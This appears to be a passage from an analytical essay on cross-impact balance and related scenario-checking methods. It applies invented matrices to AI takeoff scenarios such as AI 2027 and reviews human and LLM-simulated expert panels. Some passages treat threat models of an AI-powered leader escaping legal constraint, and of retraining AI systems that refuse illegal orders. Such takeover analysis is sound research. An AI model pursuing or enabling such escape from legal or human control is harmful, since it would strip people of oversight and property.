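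Real events could refute the rule too. Someone checking it at the end of 2026 would need to know when both governments had such projects under way and when AI first became able to triple the speed of research. The rule fails if the projects came first. Large public investments are easy to find, but the definition also requires that each government be trying to beat the other to a decisive advantage, and governments may hide or exaggerate that motive. The date for research is even harder to establish, because the factor counts a capability even if its developer has not used it. An arms race that begins after AI can triple the speed of research does not test the rule, because it would fit the rule whether or not the Centre was right about what makes governments race.

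The number of surviving combinations depends heavily on which rules a reader accepts.

| Rules applied | Combinations left |
|---|---|
| All four | 210 |
| Arms race and front-runner only | 336 |
| Front-runner only | 448 |
| None, once a Chinese front-runner is allowed | 512 |

As worded, the four rules do not show that any of the 512 combinations is impossible. The Centre doesn't present its procedure as an academic framework, and it published enough detail for others to find these faults. Still, it would be wrong to describe the remaining 210 combinations as "210 consistent scenarios".

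The rules may also omit a clash. They permit automated research in a world without useful agents, where AI can triple the speed of AI research but can't reliably complete a six-step office task. This is hard to picture, but it might just be possible if the research systems were very good at programming and very bad at everything else, so a cautious checker would mark the pair K. Marking it X would remove 84 of the 210 combinations and leave 126.

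Most of the later reduction came from grouping the remaining combinations by theme, not from clashes, and the Centre ended up writing about ten stories. One theme, a world with automated research, a narrow US lead and no safety agreement, covers 24 of the 210 combinations. The team wrote separate stories within a theme only where the other factors would change the lesson for policymakers. It then revised the drafts with outside experts. In its account of the method, the Centre doesn't mention checking the finished stories against the rules again. If it didn't, that may be why *The Plateau* breaks one.

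### What pairs cannot show

Some sets of three assumptions are inconsistent even though every pair is consistent. Suppose a developer uses 40% of its computing power to serve customers, 40% to train new models and 40% to test them for safety. Any two of these are possible together because they add up to 80%, but all three add up to 120%. A pairwise grid would not show this conflict.

The front-runner rule also has this form. The Centre allows a clear front-runner together with a narrow US lead only if there is a safety agreement, but it allows either one alone without an agreement. A pairwise grid would have to forbid the two together even with an agreement, which would remove 128 combinations instead of 64. Better wording can sometimes turn a triplet into a pair, as asking for the front-runner's nationality does here, but it can't help with the computing budget, where the problem is the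 total.

A checker could also judge triplets of states. Nine yes/no factors have 672 triplets, compared with 144 pairs. At a minute each, the pairs take under two and a half hours and the triplets more than eleven. Checking triplets would still miss clashes that appear only when four or more states are combined.

A grid also doesn't show which assumption causes the other. Ritchey fills in only half of it, because if one state is compatible with another, the reverse is also true. People may argue about causes while they decide on a mark, but the mark doesn't record what they said. A dash between "arms race" and "automated research" could mean that faster research alarms governments into racing, or that racing governments pay for faster research. The difference matters a great deal to an official deciding whether to start a national AI project.

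Pairwise checks also lose information about how strongly assumptions conflict. If pairs marked K are allowed, a combination with one doubtful pair passes, and so does a combination in which every pair is doubtful. Suppose a scenario gives one developer a long lead while its staff move to rivals, spies steal its models and older versions circulate freely. Each of these might shorten the lead by a few months without ruling it out, so none gets an X when paired with the long lead, but together they could eliminate it. To catch this, the checker has to record how strongly each state influences the others and add up those influences, as cross-impact balance does.

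## Testing whole combinations with cross-impact balance

Cross-impact balance (CIB) belongs to a family of methods that originally recorded influences between events as changes in probability. *Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994) traces the family to *Future*, a game that Gordon and Olaf Helmer designed in 1966. Each card described a possible event and its probability, and players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over and read how it changed the probabilities of other events.

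In 1968 Gordon and Hayward turned the game into a computer program. The user entered a probability for each event and a matrix of impacts between events, on a scale from −10 to +10. The program took the events in random order, used a random number to decide whether each one happened, and adjusted the probabilities of the others. It repeated this many times, and the share of runs in which an event happened became its new probability.

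### The trouble with probabilities

Later versions asked experts directly for conditional probabilities: if event *m* happens, what is the new probability of event *n*? Not every answer is possible. If *n* has a probability of 50% and *m* has a probability of 60%, then out of 100 imagined futures at least ten must contain both. The probability of *n* given *m* therefore has to lie between 10/60 and 50/60, or about 17% and 83%. Gordon gives the general rule:

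(P(n) + P(m) − 1) / P(m) ≤ P(n given m) ≤ P(n) / P(m)

Answers can pass this test and still contradict each other, as they do in Gordon's own example about the chemical industry. A sixfold expansion in the use of plastics has a probability of 15%, and more government intervention in innovation has one of 20%. If the use of plastics expands, the probability of more intervention rises to 30%. If intervention increases, the probability of the plastics expansion falls to 10%. The probability of both events is 0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5% by one calculation and 0.20 × 0.10 = 2% by the other.

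The two answers make sense as claims about causes, because growth in plastics could provoke regulation and regulation could hold plastics back. But they can't both be right as conditional probabilities, because if one event makes another more likely, the second must also make the first more likely. Gordon's limits would not apply if "if plastics expand" were read as "if plastics expand first", which could reconcile the answers by making them describe different sequences of events.

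Statisticians noticed such problems early. Jackson and Lawton (1976), in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, set out requirements for an admissible set of probabilities and proposed replacing the random runs with calculated bounds. Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, point out that the random runs also hardly ever produce a rare combination with terrible consequences, so its estimated probability is unreliable. The method was also laborious. Forty events require 1,560 conditional probabilities, and Gordon remarks that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high".

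### Adding up pushes

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, a researcher at the University of Stuttgart, developed cross-impact balance (CIB) in 2001 and published a full description in 2006. Experts rate how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, rather than estimating probabilities. The scale usually runs from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). Experts rate only direct influences, because the calculation accounts for indirect ones. They also rate each direction separately, so plastics can promote regulation while regulation hinders plastics.

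Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, gives the mathematics. Let zᵢ be the state that a combination contains for factor i, and let Cᵢⱼ(k, l) be the push from state k of factor i towards state l of factor j. The impact score of state l is the sum of the pushes it receives from the rest of the combination:

score of state l of factor j = Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

A combination is consistent if no factor has another state with a higher score than the chosen one:

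Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l), for every factor j and every state l

The "≥" sign allows ties. If a factor's chosen state scores less than the best alternative, the difference is that factor's inconsistency score. The inconsistency score of the whole combination is the highest score among its factors.

Weimer-Jehle illustrates this with five people who can agree with a statement, be indifferent to it or disagree. Tom thinks highly of Helen and is also influenced by Max. Helen listens only to Ray. Ray listens to Helen but strongly tends to take the opposite view to Max. Max listens to Tom and more closely to Nancy. Nancy takes some notice of Max, and of Helen when Helen agrees with the statement. The table tests one arbitrary combination of opinions.

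| Person | Assumed opinion | Score for agreeing | Score for indifference | Score for disagreeing | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | indifferent | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Nancy | disagrees | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Ray | agrees | 5 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Helen | agrees | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Max | disagrees | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Tom's score for agreeing is 1 because Helen's agreement contributes +3 and Max's disagreement −2. Tom and Nancy each hold an opinion that the others push them away from, so the combination is inconsistent, with a score of 2.

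An obvious repair is to give Tom and Nancy the opinions with the highest scores and then test again. Weimer-Jehle calls this procedure succession. Once Tom and Nancy agree with the statement, Max does too. This turns Ray against it, Helen follows Ray, and Tom follows Helen. The process stops with Nancy and Max agreeing and the other three disagreeing, because everyone now holds their highest-scoring opinion.

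Five people with three possible opinions each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Only two are consistent: the one just reached and the one in which everybody is indifferent. Tom and Ray hold the same opinion in both, but checking them as a pair would give no reason to link them, because neither listens to the other.

The indifferent combination depends on ties. All three opinions score 0 for four of the five people, and only Ray is pushed towards indifference. Weimer-Jehle calls a combination marginally consistent if at least one factor has such a tie. If Helen began to agree, Tom and Nancy would follow, and then Max.

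A computer can test every combination in a small matrix. For a large one, an analyst can start succession from many different combinations and record where each run ends. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* uses software called PyCIB for this and keeps Weimer-Jehle's rule unchanged, including its treatment of ties. *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, from ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart group that maintains the method, recommends it for problems that experts understand only in qualitative terms but that have too many connections to work through mentally. Most applications so far concern energy, climate and sustainability.

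### A matrix for takeoff

The same calculation works for the factors used earlier to code *AI 2027*. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic. Each row shows how strongly one state pushes towards each of the states named at the top.

| | Narrow gap | Law binds | Defences widespread | Property honoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Narrow gap** | – | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| **Law binds** | +1 | – | 0 | +3 |
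| **Defences widespread** | +1 | +1 | – | 0 |
| **Property honoured** | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

The remaining entries follow from two conventions. First, a push towards one state of a factor counts as an equal push away from the other, so a narrow gap gives "law binds" +2 and "law nominal" −2. Second, switching the source factor to its other state reverses the signs, so a decisive gap gives "law binds" −2 and "law nominal" +2.

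A scenario might give one company a decisive lead and the only strong defences, but assume that courts still restrain it and people keep their property.

| Factor | Chosen state | Its score | Score of the other state | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | decisive | −1 + 1 = 0 | +1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Law | binds | −2 − 1 = −3 | +2 + 1 = +3 | 6 |
| Defences | confined | +2 | −2 | 0 |
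| Property claims | honoured | +3 | −3 | 0 |

The assumption about the law makes this combination inconsistent, because the decisive gap and the confined defences both push the law towards "nominal" and nothing pushes it the other way. Succession changes the law to "nominal". Property then loses its only support and changes to "ignored". The resulting combination, "decisive, nominal, confined, ignored", is consistent.

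There are 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and a short argument covers them all. Only the gap acts on defences, so a narrow gap requires widespread defences and a decisive gap requires confined ones. The gap and the defences then push the law in the same direction, with a total of 2 + 1 = 3 points, so the law must bind if the gap is narrow and be nominal if it is decisive. Property follows the law. This leaves two combinations:

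- narrow gap, law binds, defences widespread, property honoured, with scores of 2, 3, 2 and 3
- decisive gap, law nominal, defences confined, property ignored, also with scores of 2, 3, 2 and 3

Neither of the two remaining combinations contains both a decisive gap and binding law. Replacing the six numbers in the table with any other positive numbers would leave the same two combinations, so an expert who disputes the size of a +2 but agrees that it is positive would reach the same result.

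The conventions helped to produce the neat division into a good world and a bad one, so that division is suspect. Weimer-Jehle proves that if every push stays the same when both its source and its target are reversed, the mirror image of every consistent combination is also consistent. The matrix above has this property by construction, so once "narrow, binds, widespread, honoured" survived, its exact opposite had to survive too, regardless of what anyone believes about decisive gaps.

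### What happens to *AI 2027*

At the end of 2030, the race ending is coded as "decisive, nominal, confined, ignored", one of the two consistent combinations. At the end of 2028, it is coded as "narrow, nominal, confined, honoured", and all four states are inconsistent, with scores of 4 for the gap, 2 for the law, 4 for defences and 6 for property.

Succession never reaches a consistent combination in this case if it changes every inconsistent factor at once. All four factors switch, which gives "decisive, binds, widespread, ignored". All four are inconsistent in that combination too, so they switch back, and the process alternates between the two combinations forever. Weimer-Jehle calls this a cycle.

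Changing one factor at a time does lead to a consistent combination, but the order determines which one. If the capability gap reacts first, it becomes decisive, the law stays nominal, and people lose their property. If the law reacts first, it begins to bind, defences spread, and the gap remains narrow. Weimer-Jehle suggests ordering factors by speed when some react much faster than others. All versions of succession have the same set of consistent combinations, but different versions can reach different combinations from the same starting point. An analyst therefore can't treat the steps as a forecast without evidence about which institutions and technologies change fastest.

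The inconsistency of the 2028 combination also doesn't show that Kokotajlo's team made a mistake. The numbers are invented, and the coding involves guesses. CIB also identifies combinations with no pressure to change, while a takeoff is a period of rapid change, so a story may pass through an inconsistent combination on its way to a consistent one. An author has more to explain if the story stays in an inconsistent combination for years.

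### Adding law-following AI

The fifth factor from the earlier coding is whether the strongest AI systems refuse illegal orders. Suppose that if they refuse, "law binds" gains 4 points and "law nominal" loses 4, and that if they don't, neither score changes. These values are outside the usual scale, but Weimer-Jehle allows larger ones for especially strong influences. No other factor in the matrix influences this one, so both of its states always score 0 and the checker may choose either.

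Without law-following AI, the same two combinations are consistent as before. With it, the law's score in a world with a decisive gap and confined defences rises from −3 to −3 + 4 = +1, so the law binds. There are now 32 combinations, and four are consistent.

| Law-following AI | Gap | Law | Defences | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | narrow | binds | widespread | honoured |
| no | decisive | nominal | confined | ignored |
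| yes | narrow | binds | widespread | honoured |
| yes | decisive | binds | confined | honoured |

The last row pairs a decisive gap with binding law, a combination the four-factor matrix ruled out. If Safer-4 follows the law, the row also matches the situation in 2030 in one version of *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, where the Oversight Committee gives up its power. The earlier coding was based on a guess that Safer-4 doesn't follow the law.

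This combination is only marginally consistent. Binding law pushes the gap towards "narrow" by 1 and confined defences push it towards "decisive" by 1, so the two states tie at 0, and any extra push towards "narrow" would eliminate the combination. All four combinations are technically marginal, because nothing acts on law-following AI and its states therefore also tie, but that tie only means that either state is consistent.

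The law's own margin is thin as well. The table shows what happens if law-following AI has a weaker effect.

| Push from law-following AI towards binding law | Consistent combinations | Do any pair a decisive gap with binding law? |
|---|---|---|
| +4 | 4 | yes |
| +3 | 5 | yes, with the law tied at 0 |
| +2 | 4 | no |

The pairing disappears when the push drops below +3, because the push then no longer cancels the 3 points on the other side. Four combinations survive at both +4 and +2, so an analyst who reported only the total would miss the change.

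Gordon recommends testing a cross-impact matrix by changing a doubtful judgement, rerunning the analysis and spending more effort on the judgements that affect the result. The five-factor matrix has seven nonzero numbers, so there are 14 ways to raise or lower one of them by a point. Two of these changes remove the combination: raising the push from binding law towards a narrow gap to +2, or lowering the push from widespread defences towards a narrow gap to 0. Three more leave it dependent on a second tie, in the law factor. The judgements to examine first are therefore about what shapes the gap, although the combination seemed to be about what makes the law bind. Deciding whether law can bind such a leader requires evidence from outside the matrix.

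### Arbitrary numbers

Many changes to the numbers in the matrix don't affect which combinations are consistent, which partly answers the objection that nobody can measure the difference between a +2 and a +3. Weimer-Jehle proves that multiplying the whole matrix by a positive number leaves the consistent combinations unchanged, so a scale from −30 to +30 works as well as one from −3 to +3. The same is true of multiplying all the pushes on a single factor by a positive number. One expert can therefore give high scores to influences on the law while another gives low scores to influences on property, without affecting the result, as long as each keeps to the same scale throughout.

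Adding the same number to all the pushes from one state towards the states of another factor is also harmless, because only the differences between those pushes affect the result. For example, a narrow gap could push "law binds" by +4 and "law nominal" by 0 instead of +2 and −2.

These proofs don't apply to changes in the spacing of the scale. If every 1 in the takeoff matrix becomes 3, every 2 becomes 4, every 3 becomes 5 and the 4 becomes 6, with the signs unchanged, the influences keep the same order of strength. But in a world with a decisive gap and confined defences, the law's score is now −4 − 3 + 6 = −1, so the law becomes nominal and the disputed combination disappears. CIB therefore needs more than a ranking of influences, because it assumes that two weak influences can outweigh a stronger one, and the chosen numbers determine when they do.

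The analyst also has to judge what effect a state's absence has, rather than simply reversing the sign of the effect of its presence. If the matrix had reversed the sign for law-following AI, its absence would have added −4 to the score for "law binds". The law could then never bind without such AI, which is hard to reconcile with the centuries in which courts enforced the law without it.

### Influences that depend on each other

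CIB adds up influences between pairs, but some influences operate only in combination. The earlier computing budget is an example. Suppose serving, training and testing each take either 40% of the total or at most 20%.

No set of additive pushes on testing can rule out 40% for all three uses without also ruling out a possible combination. To keep every possible combination, testing's two states must tie when neither serving nor training takes 40%, and also when only one of them does. Raising either one alone to 40% must therefore leave the tie unchanged. Because the pushes add, raising both also leaves it unchanged, so the method still allows the impossible budget of 120%.

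Weimer-Jehle replies with a theorem that CIB can represent any analysis with a finite number of states, though it may need extra factors. Here one extra factor is enough, "serving and training both take 40%". Serving and training each push this factor towards "yes" by 1 if they take 40% and towards "no" by 2 if they don't. If both take 40%, the total for "yes" is 1 + 1 = 2, so the factor is "yes". If only one does, the total is 1 − 2 = −1, so the factor is "no". A "yes" then pushes testing down to 20%, and a "no" has no effect. Seven of the eight budgets pass the check, and the one excluded adds up to 120%.

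The theorem shows what CIB can represent, but the checker must know about the interaction before adding the extra factor. If law-following AI restrains a leader only when outsiders can verify that it follows the law, a +4 that applies regardless of verification is wrong, and the calculation won't reveal the error. *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2023) lists context-sensitive influences among the method's limitations. Another limitation it lists is that CIB studies people's mental models of reality rather than reality itself.

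### Missing factors

Omitting a factor can undermine a result that looks robust. The four-factor matrix ruled out a decisive gap with binding law whatever positive numbers it contained, but after one more factor was added, the combination was no longer ruled out. Sensitivity tests could not have revealed this because they only vary numbers already in the matrix.

If a checker expects a known outside influence to stay fixed, such as an old and strong legal tradition, they can enter it as a constant push on the law that applies in every combination. Weimer-Jehle proves that it makes no difference which factor's rows contain the constant. A constant of +4 towards binding law would give the same two combinations as the presence of law-following AI. An influence that could go either way needs its own factor.

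### When too little survives

*Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment* (Salo, Tosoni and colleagues, 2021) argues that CIB's yes-or-no test is too strict. In one of Weimer-Jehle's published examples, only 3 of 324 combinations pass. The paper also constructs small matrices in which none pass, including one with 27 combinations. Planners who examine only the combinations that pass may underestimate the total risk, because the rejected ones can be dangerous too. For example, a planner who relied on the four-factor takeoff matrix would never consider a leader that escapes the law while its rivals could still resist it.

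Reasonable judgements can also produce an empty result. Suppose that frequent thefts of AI models make developers tighten security, tight security makes thefts rare, rare thefts make developers relax security, and lax security makes thefts frequent again. Each influence is reasonable, but none of the four combinations is stable. Weimer-Jehle proves that every matrix leads to at least one consistent combination or cycle, and the result here is a cycle. Anyone proposing a scenario in which security stays tight and thefts stay rare for ten years would need to explain why developers didn't relax.

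Analysts can also keep combinations that fail by a small amount, and Weimer-Jehle's 2023 book includes a threshold for deciding when an inconsistency is significant. In the four-factor matrix, allowing inconsistency scores of up to 4 would raise the number of combinations kept from two to six. One of the additions is "decisive, binds, widespread, honoured", so this threshold would have kept a version of the disputed pairing even without law-following AI. But with a threshold, the results again depend on the scale of the matrix. Multiplying the matrix by ten leaves the consistent combinations unchanged, but a threshold of 4 then admits none of the additions.

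Salo and colleagues prefer to return to probability. An expert estimates the factor by which one state's probability changes when another state is known to occur. Suppose a decisive gap has a probability of 20%, binding law has a probability of 50%, and a decisive gap makes binding law only 0.2 times as likely. The probability of both occurring is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 2%. The combination stays in the analysis with a small weight, which a risk assessor can multiply by the harm or benefit expected from it.

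Unlike a CIB judgment, the multiplier is the same in both directions, so it shows that two states tend to occur together but not which one brings about the other. The experts' answers must also fit a single set of probabilities for all the combinations. Salo and colleagues recommend checking each new answer against the earlier ones as the experts give it, because it is hard to tell afterwards which of many conflicting answers is wrong. Roponen and Salo accept that methods without probabilities, such as CIB, are easier to use and well suited to exploration, but the results of these methods can't be used to calculate expected harm.

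## Who supplies the judgements, and what happens when they disagree

The results of a pairwise grid or a CIB matrix can't be better than the judgements somebody enters. To fill a CIB matrix for 15 factors with three states each, somebody has to score 15 × 14 × 9 = 1,890 pushes, counting both directions.

The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* lists literature reviews, expert consultations and "experienced estimation" as possible sources of judgements. The main ways of collecting judgements differ in cost and in the errors they tend to produce.

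| Source | Cost | Typical error | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One analyst | a few days | copying a favourite theory into every cell | the written reasons repeat one idea |
| Interviews | weeks, plus the work of reconciling answers | experts understand a question differently | equal scores have incompatible reasons |
| Workshop | a day or more of everyone's time at once | forceful people settle the scores | the record contains no dissent |
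| Survey | little per person | tired or careless answers | one person gives the same answer throughout |
| Crowd | little per person, about two weeks | rating what sounds good together | good states only ever promote good states |
| Language model | hours or days, almost free | plausible but wrong answers | scores change when someone reruns or rewords the question |

Most CIB studies consult experts, though *Participatory Cross-impact Balance Analysis* (Kurniawan) proposes a more participatory approach. The Delphi method, developed at RAND in the 1950s, limits the influence of dominant people. Experts answer separately and give reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts then revise their answers. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) write in *Scalable Delphi* that three rounds take three to four months and that each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour. Panels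 can therefore be very small; *Eliciting Expert Judgements for Probabilistic Cross-Impact Assessment* (Lyly, 2020) tested a procedure on five people.

Some errors in experts' estimates are easy to find. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a Delphi study of how much AI would help ransomware attackers. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimates for AI systems of very different ability.

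### Errors inside the matrix

An expert who enters an indirect effect as a direct one counts it twice. In the takeoff matrix, a decisive gap threatens property only by weakening the law, so the direct push from the gap to property is 0. Suppose an expert enters 3 points towards "ignored" for a decisive gap and 3 towards "honoured" for a narrow one, because courts couldn't protect owners from a decisive leader. Without law-following AI, the same two combinations survive despite the mistake, because the gap and the law change together. With law-following AI, the law can bind even when the gap is decisive. The two pushes on property then cancel (3 − 3 = 0), and a new combination appears in which courts can constrain the leader but people lose their property anyway.

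To catch this, the checker can ask whether the gap would still threaten property if the law stayed binding. If not, the direct push should be 0. Separating direct from indirect effects matters because counting the indirect ones can considerably change which factors rank as most influential, as *Stability of Cross Impact Matrices* finds.

Experts may also judge how likely a state is instead of what influences it. Suppose an expert doubts that defences will ever spread, and so makes each of the other three factors in the four-factor matrix push towards "confined" by an extra point, whatever its state. Those three points outweigh the 2 points that a narrow gap gives to "widespread". Defences are then confined in every consistent combination, so the matrix rules out an outcome that the expert only thought unlikely. A push that stays the same when its source changes state is a sign of this mistake.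 Surveys of likelihood, such as the one by Kilian and colleagues, can't fill a matrix because they also measure how likely states are instead of what influences them.

A scorer's favourite theory is harder to detect because each score may be defensible. Written reasons help if they do more than repeat the score. "A decisive gap weakens the law" only restates a score of −2, but "a court can't enforce an order against a company stronger than the police" gives a reason that readers can dispute.

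### Recruiting a crowd

In *Cross-Impact Analysis with Crowdsourcing for Constructing Consistent Scenarios*, Thompson, Olugbara and Singh (2026) recruited experts through a post on X for a study of renewable energy adoption. They found 36 factors in published studies, which would have required 1,260 judgements even without dividing the factors into states. They used published estimates of how strongly the factors affect each other to select the seven most influential and uncertain. Where studies disagreed about the strength of a link, the team used the highest estimate.

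People qualified as experts if they had at least five years' experience or one published article. Within two weeks 31 people qualified, and 14 of them finished the survey. The respondents scored influences between "high" and "low" states from −2 to +2, and the team entered the median score in each cell.

Only two of the 128 combinations were consistent: all seven factors high and all seven low. In the printed matrix, all 42 pushes from high states favour other high states. Of the 42 pushes from low states, 38 favour other low states and four are zero. These signs guarantee that both combinations pass, whatever the sizes of the numbers. Thompson and colleagues accept that the result may be predictable and attribute it to their choice of subject. Another possible explanation is that respondents rated which states sound good together. People rating a takeoff matrix could easily make the same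 mistake if one state of every factor is obviously the nicer one.

To get a third scenario, the team accepted inconsistency scores of up to 2. It calls this scenario the "base case", although four of the scenario's seven factors fail the ordinary test. Thompson (2026), in *A methodology for consistent scenario construction*, applies the method to AI in higher education and loosens the threshold to 4. The method would be harder to apply to takeoff, because its early steps need a large published literature, which new fields lack.

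### A panel played by one model

Andrew Ross and Alan Ross replaced the experts altogether. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, one language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, plays five experts who build a CIB matrix for Germany's energy transition up to 2050. Their fields are policy, technology, infrastructure and markets, society, and the international context. The simulated workshop has five phases:

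1. The panel agrees on the scope and the rules of discussion.
2. It chooses the factors, 15 in this case.
3. It defines three states for each factor.
4. It scores every push on the usual CIB scale and gives each score a confidence code from 1 to 5.
5. It sets the starting states for 2025, forbidden combinations and any special rules. One such rule makes fast permitting do more for the electricity grid when public acceptance is high.

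The simulated experts have instructions to challenge each other and not to agree too quickly. Dissent appears in the transcript, but the panel must settle on one answer for each item.

A program then simulates 10,000 paths from 2025 to 2050 in five-year steps. In each run it draws every score at random around the panel's figure, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for scores given with the most confidence and 1.5 for those given with the least. These deviations grow 50% by 2050. The program also adds random shocks to the matrix and the impact scores.

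The share of paths in line with net-zero emissions rises by 2050 because the panel's scores favour that outcome as policy, renewables and the grid develop. A second simulated panel, of ten stakeholders such as industry and civil society, chose one of four candidate paths. A third, of three modelling experts, turned the chosen path into figures such as carbon prices. On that path, climate policy tightens only in 2045, and the path ends with little use of hydrogen and emissions in line with net zero.

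The stakeholders' choice of a net-zero path is weak evidence about Germany's future, since they were instructed to prefer one. The policy tightening in 2045 and a later fall in public acceptance came from random transitions, not from the influences in the matrix. The description of the path also seems to contradict itself, with a decisive shift in 2035 in one passage and flat emissions through 2040 in another.

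Ross and Ross warn that a path can pass the CIB test and still make an incoherent story, so people may need to check it at several stages. They say that their results depend on how they set up the panel and that the story's causal language doesn't establish causes. Like ordinary CIB, their method doesn't model abrupt breaks with the existing system.

Ross and Ross estimate that their approach, in which one model plays all five experts, takes days instead of months. They published the transcripts so that readers can trace each decision, but these exceed 250,000 words, or almost 17 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. They don't compare their matrix with one made by people. Agreement among the five experts is weak evidence, because the model may repeat the same mistake five times. The model also assigns the confidence codes, so if it assigns high confidence to a wrong score, the random draws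 will hardly vary that score. Ross and Ross mention that different models could play different experts.

### How closely models and people agree

Nobody seems to have published a cell-by-cell comparison of a CIB matrix made by a model with one made by people. The closest test uses fuzzy cognitive maps, in which each influence has a weight from −1 to +1. *The Agentic Leash* (Panda, Adigun and Kosko, 2026) compares maps that Gemini and a person each made from the same short text about AI. The maps had different numbers of factors and links, but their shared factors settled into the same repeating cycle. This suggests that the model can extract causal claims from a text, but doesn't show that it can judge whether the claims are true.

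The model also needed step-by-step instructions, because simpler prompts often led it to confuse positive and negative influences. When Gemini and ChatGPT each mapped a longer article under the same instructions, Gemini found 15 factors and ChatGPT found 20. The combined map had 24 factors, so only 11 were in both.

Agreement among experts varies widely across other rating tasks. *InsightPro* (2026) had three experts rate 72 research ideas. Their scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.57, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the average correlation between pairs of 16 experts was only 0.158, while the model's correlation with the experts' average score was 0.715. That comparison favours the model, because averaging removes much of the noise in individual scores. Given the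 low pairwise agreement, a typical expert would correlate with the average of the other 15 at roughly 0.34, still well below the model's figure.

*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found that models' answers to security surveys varied between runs and only weakly matched those of human experts. The six human experts also disagreed widely. *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation* (2025), which used simulated experts to weight the criteria for judging cybersecurity training systems, warns that adding policy analysts or auditors would probably shift the weights. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) worried about the lack of validation but were keen to test whether models could replace human experts.

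A useful comparison of two experts has to include their verdicts as well as their scores, because highly correlated scores can still lead to different verdicts. Suppose two experts agree on six of the seven nonzero numbers in the five-factor takeoff matrix, but one gives law-following AI a push of 4 and the other gives it a push of 2. Their seven scores correlate at 0.76, yet only the first expert's matrix allows a decisive gap together with binding law.

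### Rival theories of takeoff

Pooling judgements makes sense when people know different parts of the same system. *Causal Learning Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (Lin et al., 2026) proposes building large causal graphs from the partial, noisy beliefs of many people or AI agents. But pooling can mislead when people hold opposing theories. If seven experts score an influence +2 and seven score it −2, the median is 0, meaning no influence, which none of them believes.

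It is better to fill in one matrix per theory and compare the results. Suppose two camps accept the five-factor takeoff matrix except for two numbers, again invented. The runaway camp thinks the leader's AI speeds up research faster than rivals can copy it, so it adds a constant push of 3 towards a decisive gap. It also thinks a leader can retrain an AI that refuses orders, so it sets the push from law-following AI towards binding law at only 2. The catch-up camp thinks rivals copy quickly, so it adds a constant push of 3 towards a narrow gap. It also thinks retraining is hard to hide, so it sets the push from law-following AI at 6.

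| View of the gap | View of law-following AI | Consistent combinations | Do any pair a decisive gap with binding law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| runaway | runaway | 2 | no |
| runaway | catch-up | 2 | yes |
| catch-up | runaway | 2 | no |
| catch-up | catch-up | 2 | no |
| average | average | 4 | yes |

Averaging the two camps' numbers reproduces the original five-factor matrix, which allows a decisive gap with binding law even though neither camp's own matrix does. Panda and colleagues likewise found that a mixture of two maps produced cycles of its own. They consider this an advantage, and it may be one when each map describes the same system incompletely. Their formula also treats a factor missing from one map as having no influence there, so in an equal mixture a link involving that factor loses half its strength because one mapmaker left the factor out.

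The mixed rows of the table show where the camps disagree. If the runaway camp changed its mind about retraining, it would have to accept that law can bind a leader with a decisive gap. But the catch-up camp could change its mind about retraining without changing any verdict, because the gap never becomes decisive in its matrix. Random variation of the kind Ross and Ross use is a poor substitute for this comparison, because it changes each cell independently, whereas a rival theory changes several cells together.

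In every row, a decisive gap coexists with binding law only if the strongest AI follows the law, and people keep their property only where the law binds. The camps here share the numbers behind these two verdicts, so their agreement adds no evidence. Each camp should instead fill in the whole matrix independently. When there are too many experts to compare in detail, the analyst can start with those who affect the answer most. *Combining Relevant Expert Knowledge Using Mixtures of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2026) measures an expert's effect by how far the result from that expert's map differs from the pooled map's result.

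Some disagreements come from the wording of the question. Lorenz and Fritz repeated a human study of ransomware risk with panels of simulated experts and found a systematic difference between the two. They used the written reasons to trace the difference to an ambiguous question. When they clarified the question and ran the panels again, the estimates became consistent.

### Judging what nobody has seen

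Nobody has experience of AI far beyond human ability, so a critic can fairly object that there are no experts to consult for a takeoff matrix. Another experiment by Lorenz and Fritz supports the objection. They asked simulated panels to predict how well an AI agent would do on cybersecurity tests from other agents' results. Predictions from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since overtaken, correlated with the true results at 0.91 to 0.98. On one of the three tests, however, the largest error came where the agent outperformed every agent the panel had been shown. Judging superhuman AI always requires that kind of extrapolation. The simulated panels also differed most from human ones on long-range forecasts and open-ended quantities, where the human experts were least certain.

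The objection applies more to some cells than to others. For example, lawyers and historians know a good deal about how courts protect property, though they may disagree about how much of that knowledge would still apply during takeoff.

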